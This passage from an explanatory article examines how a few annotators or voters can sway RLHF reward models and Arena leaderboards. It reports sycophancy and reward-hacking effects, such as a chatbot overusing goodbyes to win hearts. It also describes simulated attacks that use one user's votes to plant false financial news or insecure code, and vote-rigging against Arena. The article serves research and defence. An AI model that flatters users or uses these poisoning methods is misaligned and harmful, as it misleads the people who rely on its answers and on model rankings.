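Amplification is sometimes useful. By the same formula, an answer that 80% of people prefer ends up with a probability of 99.9999%. The developer wants this result if the other 20% clicked the wrong button. Slocum and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. Amplification does harm when people really disagree, or when a minority of people supplied most of the labels.

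Their alternative splits the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model near the original and one that rewards variety. At one setting, an initially neutral model would write each answer in proportion to its votes, so the long answer would appear 65% of the time instead of 99.8%. Even then, the 65% includes the 15 points that the heavy annotator added. A milder setting worked best in their experiments, because quality fell as variety rose.

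The formula also assumes perfect optimisation and answers that differ only in length. If a short answer is ahead by 2 because it is more accurate, a length bonus of 0.62 does not put the longer answer ahead. The heavy annotator's habit matters most when the answers would otherwise score about the same.

Some developers instead generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score, so the size of its lead hardly matters. If a model writes four equally good answers, each with an even chance of being long, the highest-scoring one is long 94% of the time, whether the bonus for length is 0.62 or 0.01.

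### Amplification in real reward models

Researchers have observed this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions and added signs that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

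They then had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others. The difference in average score therefore predicted whether agreement would increase or decrease. The experiment did not trace the reward models' scores to individual annotators, so it does not show what any one of them contributed.

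In theory, a small source can matter because Bradley-Terry scores depend on the logarithm of the odds, so a few one-sided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the time against nine-tenths of the correcting responses, but only 1% of the time against the remaining tenth. They win 54% of all comparisons but score 0.09 lower on average than the correcting responses. An annotator who handles a small set of responses and always votes the same way could have this effect. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a constructed example in which a small fraction of users with a strong preference determines nearly everything the trained model does, although most users slightly prefer another option.

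The reward model may also exaggerate a weak pattern in its labels before the chatbot's training begins, a risk that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes. The fitted lead would then exceed 0.62.

A model's habit can spread beyond the prompts on which training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures. The reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers with creature words. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Although OpenAI applied the reward only when the personality was on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off.

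The source here was a reward signal, not a person, but an annotator's fondness for a phrase might spread in the same way, even if all their labels were about one subject. Removing the source may also come too late. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

### What a model learns about the people behind its data

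*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) is the founding experiment on heavy annotators. It tested BERT, a language model released in 2018, on three language-understanding datasets. Crowdworkers had written the questions or sentences in these datasets, and a few people had written most of them.

| Dataset | Writers | Examples | Largest writer's share | Accuracy without writer's identity | Accuracy with it | Change in accuracy on unseen minor writers |
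|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 24% | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 17% | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 10% | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Including the writer's identity with each example improved the model's accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The model could also often identify the writer from the text. Its recognition score for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA was 0.8 out of 1.

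Geva and colleagues then tested the model on work by people who had contributed nothing to its training data, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. The table's last column gives results for groups of five people who had each written little. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by up to 23 points. The largest drop was measured on only about 44 questions, but a fall in every group is hard to attribute to chance.

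When Geva and colleagues held out the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, accuracy on that person's questions was 0.9 points below the random split, which is within the noise, so the dominant writer was not behind the 23-point drop. The larger drops are consistent with a different problem, which is that a model that learns mostly from a few prolific people may do badly on everyone else's questions. The experiment also measured accuracy only on the held-out person's own questions, so it doesn't show that person's influence, meaning how far their work changed the model's answers to other people's questions.

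Geva and colleagues also tested whether some writers' questions were simply harder. They moved between 10 and 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size the same. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The model evidently picks up one person's habits from a small sample, since 10% of the largest OpenBookQA writer's examples is only about 130 questions. Accuracy changed little on MNLI, perhaps because it has far more data and its examples are spread more evenly among writers.

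These results may overstate the problem for preference data, because someone who picks one of two answers reveals much less than someone who writes a question. But annotators sometimes write the prompts too, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in their conversations with the model. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic, since a person with a mistaken belief may both express it in the prompt and reward the answer that agrees with it.

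### Reward models and new people

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full set of tests on preference data. One obstacle is that few datasets include several people's labels for each item and record who gave each one, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out. But several projects have tested reward models on people who weren't in the training data.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which participants from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. A reward model trained on 1,113 people's ratings picked the preferred answer 64% of the time for 278 others. This is modest, since guessing would get 50%. The result can't be compared with the OpenBookQA drops, which measure the difference from a random split.

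Raj also estimated how each person uses the rating scale, with a slope and a starting level. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls them towards the average. The weight on a person's own estimate is

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V},$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much people truly differ and $V$ is the uncertainty of that person's estimate. This reduced the typical error in predicted scores from 25.5 points to 23.3 on a 100-point scale. It did not change how often the model picked the right answer, because stretching or shifting all of a person's scores leaves their order the same. The method can therefore correct for a strict rater but not for one who always prefers long answers.

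The average gives more weight to people with more ratings. In the running example, the heavy annotator's slope would count about thirty times as much as anyone else's if everyone's ratings were equally noisy and the answers they rated were equally varied. The method would pull the other 70 estimates towards an average that depends heavily on one person's ratings.

Papers on personalised reward models now commonly report accuracy separately for people in the training data and for new people, a distinction that *LoRe* (2025) sets out. *CoPL* (2025) found that, once its model had some labels from each new user, it predicted their choices about as well as those of users it had trained on, which resembles the recovery on OpenBookQA. In the same project as *CoPL*, a reward model that treated everyone alike was right on 75% of pairs where two groups of users agreed, but only 50% where they disagreed.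 When the groups are the same size, such a model can hardly exceed 50% on the disputed pairs, because any choice that is right for one group is wrong for the other. If a single source supplied most of the labels on those pairs, the model would predict that source's choices.

Collecting more labels from the same people does not solve this. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analysed a dataset in which $m$ people give $n$ labels each. They bounded the difference between a reward model's error on those labels and its error on the whole population. With many people, the bound is approximately

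$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)},$$

where $W$ is the average variation in error within one person's labels, $B$ is the variation between people's average errors, and $g$ depends on how certain the guarantee should be. As with the mean score in the first section, extra labels per person reduce only one of the two terms, here the one with $W$. Suppose $W$ is nine times $B$. Going from nine labels per person to an unlimited number then shrinks the bound by 29%, and doubling the number of people does just as much.

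For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when each label comes from a different person. The bound assumes everyone gives the same number of labels, so it does not cover a person who gives 30% of the labels. The first section's formula for the mean suggests that unequal shares would be worse.

### One user's upvotes and downvotes

Products such as ChatGPT also collect feedback from ordinary users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) showed that one user's upvotes and downvotes can change a model's behaviour for everyone. Their simulated user could only write prompts and vote. They mixed this user's votes with ordinary feedback, trained a model on the combined data and asked it to choose between a good response and the one the user had promoted.

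| What the user promoted | User's votes | Ordinary feedback | Model prefers it without the user's votes | Model prefers it with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65%, in two versions |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 to 3% | 53% |

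The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would probably have missed the problem. The 2026 workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effects persist under a second training method.

Diluting the user's votes with ordinary feedback reduced their effect surprisingly little. Between the two rows on financial news, the user's share of the data falls from 33% to 9%, but the effect only falls from 58 points to 41. The ordinary feedback was about other subjects, so the user still supplied close to 100% of the feedback on financial news in both cases, and the rest did little to train the model to reject the false news.

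The experiments used one fairly weak model with 7 billion parameters. The ordinary feedback was simulated too, and came from a dataset the model had already trained on. The user's share is at least 9% throughout the table, which one person would struggle to reach in a product with hundreds of millions of users, unless very few of them gave feedback or the developer selected a small sample. The training methods also learned directly from the votes, without a separate reward model. The results show that the weakness exists, but not how many votes an attack on a large commercial model would take.

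### Meta's reward model for "love" reactions

Meta has trained a reward model on live feedback from users of its Meta AI chatbot, who could hold down on a message and choose a heart (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users did this for about 0.1% of messages. Meta trained the model to predict which messages would get a heart, using a million examples, of which 100,000 had received one.

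Raising the proportion of hearts from 0.1% to 10% gives more influence to people who react often. At the normal rate, 100,000 hearts come from about 100 million messages. If one person gave 1,000 of those hearts, 0.001% of the messages would supply 1% of the positive examples.

Han and colleagues don't report how many people gave hearts or how many each person gave, and they don't describe a per-user limit. They tried filtering out data that penalised proper refusals, but this helped only marginally, so they applied no major filtering and kept adversarial examples. They used a separate safety reward model to offset the bias against refusals. That model might also offset the influence of a user who promotes dangerous answers, but probably not of one who promotes a harmless verbal habit.

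With a higher weight on the new reward model, users gave 28% more hearts, but the average score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%. The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. Hearts were rare in the training data, but messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training, the share of messages with the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

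Nothing suggests that one person caused this. Hearts were especially common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they may over-represent people who talk to the chatbot for company. Without counts per user, outsiders cannot tell whether the pattern came from many users or a small group of enthusiasts.

The same gap affects the evaluation. A version with a lower weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the original, which is only 97 extra hearts per million prompts. Two or three users could have given them all. The significance test treated every prompt as independent, so it does not account for this. The 28% increase, or 280 extra hearts per million prompts, would be harder for so few users to produce.

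*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering labels by each user's history. The pipeline shows users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, estimates how attentive each user is from how often they prefer the stronger model's answer, and keeps only attentive users' labels. This should remove people who click at random, but an attentive person with an unusual preference, or an attacker who votes sensibly most of the time, could still pass.

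### Honest habits and deliberate attacks

A label has the same effect on a reward model whether the annotator sincerely likes long answers or wants to sabotage the model. But an attacker can concentrate on a subject that nobody else has rated, while an honest annotator usually labels whatever the developer assigns. An honest annotator can get a large share of the data more easily than an attacker, because a developer may assign 30% of it to one reliable worker.

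The evidence is more direct for attacks, because Hilel and colleagues added one user's votes and measured the change. For honest annotators, the OpenBookQA experiment shows that models learn individual writers' habits, and *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that biased labels are not uncommon in real preference data. None of the studies above trained a reward model with and without one honest annotator's many preference labels. The factor of 490 therefore comes from a formula and an assumed habit, and nobody has measured it in a real annotation team.

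Honest habits may be harder to detect than the running example suggests. Lambert notes that a preference for long answers is easier to find and correct than sycophancy, which instructions to annotators often don't cover. Removing a few bad annotators would not be enough, because Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate group of unreliable people in their two datasets. Inconsistency varied gradually from one annotator to the next. Strategyproof methods remove only the reason to lie, so they don't help with honest habits. User-level privacy limits each contributor's influence, whether honest or dishonest.

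Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material or other stressful conditions could also change which answers a whole workforce of annotators prefers. Like the shared leanings in the first section, a lasting shift in one direction would not average out as the dataset grew. This is still a hypothesis, and they propose to test it first on the outputs of public models.

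## How few votes change a ranking of AI models

A very active voter can affect a public leaderboard much as a heavy annotator affects a reward model. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, the leading models' scores are so close that very few votes can change their order, although nobody has shown that any one voter has done so.

### From blind votes to ranks

Besides picking one of the two anonymous answers, a visitor to Arena can vote that they tie or that both are bad. In the fit that Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe, each win counts as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. Arena reports the scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a model that leads another by $\Delta$ points beats it with probability

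$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In the previous section, the heavy annotator raised the long answer's win rate from 50% to 65%. The same increase in a model's win rate would raise its rating by 108 points.

The gaps at the top are much smaller. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top 50 models were within 50 points of one another on May 4, 2026. It puts the first model's chance of beating the fiftieth at 53%, but the formula gives 57%. Neighbouring models were about one point apart on average, which gives the higher-rated one a 50.14% chance of winning. Two such models would have to meet about 480,000 times before a lead that small reached two standard errors.

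Arena therefore shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, giving the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. This shows the uncertainty that a single number leaves out. But Huang, Shen and colleagues point out that the usual method for calculating these intervals assumes independent votes, and one person may cast many. The intervals can then be too narrow, like the ordinary error bars in the first section.

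### Removing the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. For each vote, they estimated how much the gap between two models would change without it. They then deleted the votes with the largest effects and refitted the ranking to confirm that the order had changed. The search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order, so the true minimum may be lower than the figures below.

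| Leaderboard | Judges | Deleted votes that change the leader | Share of votes | Deleted votes that change the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% | 40 |
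| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 92 |

The last column uses confidence intervals, so several models can tie for first, and a change means that any model joins or leaves that group. Chatbot Arena was less fragile by this measure, but 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, were still enough to change the group.

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence on scores, as surprising labels do in a reward model. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, mostly against opponents of equal strength. Deleting one ordinary defeat raises its score by about 0.07 points, while deleting a defeat that had only a 5% chance raises it by about 0.13. Deleting two such upsets therefore raises it by about a quarter of a point, which can change first place only if the leaders are nearly tied.

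MT-bench was much more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the likely reasons are its 80 carefully designed questions and its expert annotators. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly robust when an AI model did the judging. MT-bench also compares only six models, and the leader may have been further ahead. Deleting 17 games, chosen by the same method, could change the top team in a ranking based on 109,892 professional basketball games, so this fragility is not specific to AI or to careless voters.

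These results describe a worst case, in which someone sees every vote and deletes the ones whose removal most changes the ranking. Random deletions had far less effect. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the same model stayed first in 77% of trials. When they deleted a random 0.1%, or 57 votes, it stayed first in 97%. On every other leaderboard they tested, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials that deleted a random 1%.

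One person's votes are usually somewhere between these cases. If a visitor who cast 57 votes has the same preferences as everyone else, removing those votes should have about the same effect as removing 57 at random. If the visitor always prefers the same style of answer, the effect is likely to be larger, because the votes push the same models in the same direction.

### Adding votes on purpose

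Two studies simulated attacks on copies of Arena's records of about 1.7 million votes. In both, the attacker guessed which models wrote the answers and voted accordingly.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that roughly a thousand votes can shift a model's rank if the platform has no defences. Moving the second model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth to first took 3,127. The number of votes needed to gain a single place ranged from 322 (fifth to fourth) to 1,236 (fourth to third). Raising the last of 129 models by four places took 381 votes.

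The 696 votes were 0.04% of all votes on the site, but they equalled 3.5% of the votes the promoted model already had. Like the annotator who gave every label on tax, a source can supply a small share of the whole dataset but a much larger share of the part that matters.

The attacker must also enter far more battles than they vote in, because the target model appears in few of them. In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, casting those 696 votes took about 45,000 battles. A platform that monitors only votes would miss most of this activity.

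Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also improve the target's rank by voting in battles where the target does not appear. The Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the scores together. If the target has often beaten model B, a vote that raises B's score also raises the target's, because those wins now count as wins over a stronger model. A vote against a rival just above the target can also lower the rival's score enough for the target to pass it.

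In Min and colleagues' main simulation, 20,000 added votes raised the target model by about four places when the attacker rigged only the battles that included it, and by about ten when the attacker rigged every battle. When none of the battles included the target, it still rose five or six places. Most of these targets were well down the ranking, including one that started in 92nd place, so the results do not show how far the top models would move. The researchers count every battle the attacker takes part in as a vote, so their 20,000 votes are comparable to the 45,000 battles above, not to the 696 votes.

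The same mathematics applies to honest voters. Someone who consistently prefers long answers can change the rank of a model they have never seen, because their votes change the scores of the models it has been compared with.

Min and colleagues also tested defences, including one that deletes any new vote for a model whose chance of winning was below a set level. At the strictest setting, which deletes votes for models with less than a 30% chance, the target still rose six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the loosest setting.

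This defence would also distort a ranking based on honest votes. If one model should beat another 75% of the time, the strict filter deletes all its new losses and keeps all its new wins. People with unusual but sincere tastes would lose many of their votes.

### Careless votes

Some visitors may vote at random because they came for free access to the models and don't care about the ranking. To test how much this could matter, Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, assumed the votes were sincere, and replaced some with random ones.

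| Model | Original rank | With 1% random votes | With 5% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Random votes favour no model and pull every win rate toward 50%. If a model wins 60% of its battles and 10% of the votes become random, its win rate falls to 59% on average. This brings the scores closer together without changing their expected order by much, so most of the movement probably came from chance. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, which made their scores more sensitive to chance.

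Arena can't easily find careless voters by looking for disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If careful people agree this little, a voter who often disagrees with others may be careless or just have different preferences.

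Zhao and colleagues assumed their 10% figure because they could not estimate what fraction of real votes are careless. No study had described how an average Arena visitor behaves.

### Arena's safeguards

Both groups that simulated attacks reported the problem to Arena in 2024, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with its developers on defences. Arena said in a note in their paper that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The live site already had some protections, such as bot checks and limits on voting, so the figure of a thousand votes never applied to it.

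According to its May 2025 policy, LMArena limited daily votes per network address, ran automated bot checks on every chat and vote, and reduced the weight of the most frequently repeated prompts. It also looked for malicious users and delayed the release of rankings to give staff time to deal with problems. It planned further defences, such as statistical methods and optional logins.

These measures make an attack more expensive but not impossible. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past the bot checks, voting "tie" each time to avoid helping any model. Because the test dates from 2024, it doesn't show how well the current protections work.

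The policy did not state the daily limit. If it were 50 votes, an attacker with one address could cast 696 votes in 14 days. If the limit applied to battles instead of votes, the 45,000 battles would take 900 days. A daily limit does not cap a person's total contribution, so an honest enthusiast who cast 50 votes every day would have cast 18,250 after a year, all within the rules.

Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 no longer lists the safeguards. Arena may still use them and prefer not to tell attackers what it checks. The policy also requires fewer votes, with a minimum of 1,000. In 2025, Arena tested a public model until it had 3,000 votes, or stopped earlier if its score was already clearly distinct from the scores of neighbouring models.

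A model's score has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes against equal opponents, compared with about 6 points after 3,000. One person also has more influence on a new model's score. Suppose someone casts 100 of a model's first 1,000 votes and picks it 70% of the time because they like its style, while everyone else picks it half the time. Its score rises by 14 points, more than a quarter of the range that covered the top 50 models in May 2026. However, if the model appears in 2% of battles, this person would have to vote in about 5,000 battles to see it 100 times. One person is more likely to have this much influence when a site shows a new model often or has few visitors.

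### Who cast the votes

To measure one voter's influence, an outsider has to know which votes came from the same person. Arena once published a log that comes close to showing this. The log, from August 2024, contains 1,799,991 battles, each with a code derived from the voter's network address.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used this log to study how voters' standards changed. The log contains 491,867 voter codes, with about 3.7 votes per code. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout the period, or roughly 55 to 70 such votes each. The effective number of sources for these votes is therefore at most about 90,000. The paper does not give the largest individual share, but probably nobody came close to the 30% share of the heavy annotator in the running example.

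A code identifies a device or network, not a person. Everyone in an office may share one code, while someone who votes at home and at work may have two. The true concentration could be higher or lower.

Experienced voters in the log do judge differently. In the same month and on the same pair of models, people who had already cast at least ten votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely than others to say that both answers were bad. They resemble the strict film raters on IMDb, but their strictness matters less for a ranking, because rejecting both answers favours neither model. Over the whole period, the share of these verdicts on the same pairs of models rose by 1.71 points a month. The rise was still 1.65 points without the most active 1% of voters, so they did not cause it.

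This kind of check is not possible with more recent data. Moondra and colleagues used about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models from a later Arena dataset. They note that because the dataset does not identify voters, they had to treat each vote as a separate user, although one person may have voted many times.

This matters most for small groups of votes. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings by language, task and time, and found that the five leading models moved by 5 to 14 places on average between the overall ranking and those for individual language families. They included every group with at least 50 votes. A typical member of the most active 1% of voters in the 2024 log cast enough votes to fill a group of 50 alone. Without voter codes, nobody outside Arena can tell whether one person supplied all the votes in a group.

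Outsiders can also obtain less of the data than Arena once promised. In its 2025 policy, Arena said that from July of that year it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, including the models and the outcomes. The April 2026 version says that Arena releases "a fraction of the data", and *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps this wording. Even a complete file of models and outcomes would not show which votes came from the same voter. Arena could add a random code for each voter and leave out the prompts. The resulting data would reveal much less about people than their conversations do.

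No published study seems to have refitted Arena's ranking without its most active honest voters, so their effect is unknown, but it could be large enough to matter. If the people who cast 22% of the votes chose one model 55% of the time and everyone else chose it 50% of the time, its score would be about 8 points higher than without them. With the top 50 models spaced evenly over 50 points, that would move it up about eight places. If the most active voters have the same preferences as everyone else, removing them would leave the ranking about the same, apart from chance. Researchers could test this for the models of 2024 by refitting the August log, but only Arena has the data for current models.

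## How a pipeline can find a dominant source

Outsiders cannot tell whether one voter moved Arena's current ranking, but the people who run a leaderboard or train a reward model can check their own data. The checks range from adding one column to a table and doing some arithmetic to retraining a model several times.

### A code for every source

Every other check depends on knowing which judgments came from the same person. A random code for each annotator is enough to show this without names. The code has to stay attached to each label while the team merges datasets, removes duplicates and filters out bad examples, because each step can change each annotator's share of the labels. If a filter discards half of the 70 ordinary annotators' labels and none of the heavy annotator's, the heavy annotator's share rises from 30% to 46%.

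With these codes, the team can calculate every source's share and the effective number of sources for the data that actually goes into training. It should repeat the calculation within each language and topic. Suppose 120 of the 10,000 comparisons are about tax, and one annotator labeled 80 of them and 40 others labeled one each. That annotator supplied 0.8% of all labels but 67% of those on tax, where the effective number of sources is only 2.2.

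These figures cost almost nothing, but they describe share, not influence.

### Removing one source and refitting

The leave-one-source-out test measures influence directly. The team removes everything that came from one source, recomputes the aggregate and compares the two results.

In the version of the running example where the heavy annotator always picks the long answer and the other 70 are evenly split, the long answer wins 65% of the 10,000 comparisons. Removing the heavy annotator lowers that to 50%, a change of 15 points. Removing any one of the others raises it to 65.15% (6,450 of 9,900), a change of 0.15 points. The heavy annotator contributed 3,000 labels, but deleting that many at random would typically move the result by only about 0.3 points, so the 15-point change comes from whose labels the team removed, not from how many.

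Refitting an average or a leaderboard takes little enough compute that a team can do it without each source in turn. A reward model must be retrained for each removal, so a team may test only its largest few sources. Training runs can also differ by chance, so the team should train several models with random labels removed to learn how much variation is normal.

The test can find only the changes that the team measures. When Hilel and colleagues added one user's votes for false financial news, the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A team worried about long answers should measure how often the reward model scores a long answer higher than an equally good short one, and do the same for other habits it suspects.

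When two sources share a habit, removing only one shows just part of their combined effect. Suppose two annotators give 1,500 labels each and both always pick the long answer. Removing either one lowers the win rate from 65% to 59%, while removing both lowers it to 50%. It therefore makes sense to remove whole groups too, such as everyone from one vendor or everyone who trained with the same instructor.

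A large change also does not mean the source was wrong. Removing the only tax expert would change a reward model's answers about tax, probably for the worse.

Published tests of this kind are rare. Chen and colleagues dropped Arena's most active 1% of voters to test a trend in the verdicts, not to test the ranking.

### Error bars that treat each person as a cluster

Ordinary error bars assume that every judgment is independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained how to correct this when an AI evaluation contains groups of related questions, such as several questions about the same passage. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ in group $c$, $\bar s$ is the mean and $n$ is the number of items, the clustered standard error is

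$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

SE is the ordinary standard error. For every pair of items in the same group, the sum includes the product of their scores' deviations from the mean. If scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, these products are mostly positive and the error bar widens. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

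Miller groups by question, but the formula works equally well when grouping by annotator. In the running example, the ordinary standard error of the 65% win rate is 0.5 points and the clustered one is 10.6. The 95% interval widens from 64–66% to 44–86%, which includes an even split. If the heavy annotator were evenly split like the others, the clustered error would also be about 0.5 points. A wide clustered interval is therefore a sign that sources disagree, but one source can still have a large share when the interval is narrow.

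Clustered errors are unreliable when one cluster is very large (see the first section). The jackknife is a more cautious estimate, calculated by squaring each change in the leave-one-source-out results, adding the squares and taking the square root. Here it gives 15 points, nearly all of it from one person. Neither the clustered error nor the jackknife estimate is precise, but both show that the ordinary error bar is far too narrow.

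The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations, computing clustered errors from a table of evaluation items. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual clustered intervals can fail and recommends a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the data and the choice of groups. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that intervals for average human ratings were at least 10% wider after allowing for dependence within conversations. In their study of Arena, Chen and colleagues got a standard error of 0.07 points for their main trend when they clustered by pair of models, and 0.18 when they also clustered by week. An annotation team may need to allow for dependence among ratings from the same vendor, or from a week when everyone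 received new instructions, as well as among ratings from the same person.

Taking individual raters' behaviour into account also changes how many raters an evaluation needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that tracked each rater's behaviour across items with simulations that did not. This tracking raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments.

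### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a reward model for each of 71 annotators may cost too much. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. If $f$ is any number computed from the model, such as its average score gap between long and short answers, then removing label $i$ from a dataset of $n$ labels changes $f$ by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i.$$

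Here $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how label $i$ moved the model's parameters during training, and $\nabla f$ describes how $f$ changes with each parameter. The matrix $H$ accounts for how tightly the whole dataset constrains the parameters, since a label has less effect where many other labels counteract it.

A language model has too many parameters for $H^{-1}$ to be calculated exactly. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* approximates it and compresses the record for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence scores took another 92 seconds.

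The researchers tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They then looked for the labels that made the reward model worse on a separate validation set of trustworthy comparisons. When a flipped label was paired at random with an unflipped one, the method rated the flipped label as more suspicious 80% of the time in the length experiment and 71% in the sycophancy experiment. Other methods that score each label reached about 60%, compared with 50% for chance.

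The method also found problems in the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels to be right and called the other 15 ties, so deleting everything the method flags would discard many good labels.

Results depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough if they resembled the training data, but the 80% fell to 62% when the validation set came from a different dataset. Someone also has to decide what a good answer looks like before choosing those comparisons. If the team prefers long answers, the method will flag the annotators who don't.

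The study scored labels one at a time. A team that knows who gave each label could average the scores by annotator, which should make the signal much clearer. If the scores follow bell curves, a success rate of 80% means that biased labels score 1.2 standard deviations higher on average. An annotator with a tenth of their labels biased would then average 0.12 standard deviations higher than an unbiased colleague. With 100 labels, that difference is barely more than the average's standard error of 0.10. With 3,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.018 and the bias is obvious, so heavy annotators would be the easiest to check.

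The sum can understate a heavy annotator's effect, because the formula assumes the team removes only a little data. In the running example, removing the heavy annotator lowers the long answer's lead from 0.62 to zero, but the summed scores predict a fall of only 0.46. For an ordinary annotator, the prediction is almost exact. The sums should therefore still identify the right person, and the team can measure the actual effect by retraining without that person's labels. No published experiment seems to have tested this combination on real annotators.

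### Tests for unusual voters

A public leaderboard has too many voters to examine one by one, so some sites use statistical tests to look for suspicious ones. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the test that Arena's developers built, which compares a voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models.

Each vote is 1 if the voter preferred the second model of the pair and 0 if they preferred the first. The test then calculates

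$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of earlier votes on this pair that are at least as high}}{1+\text{number of earlier votes on this pair}}.$$

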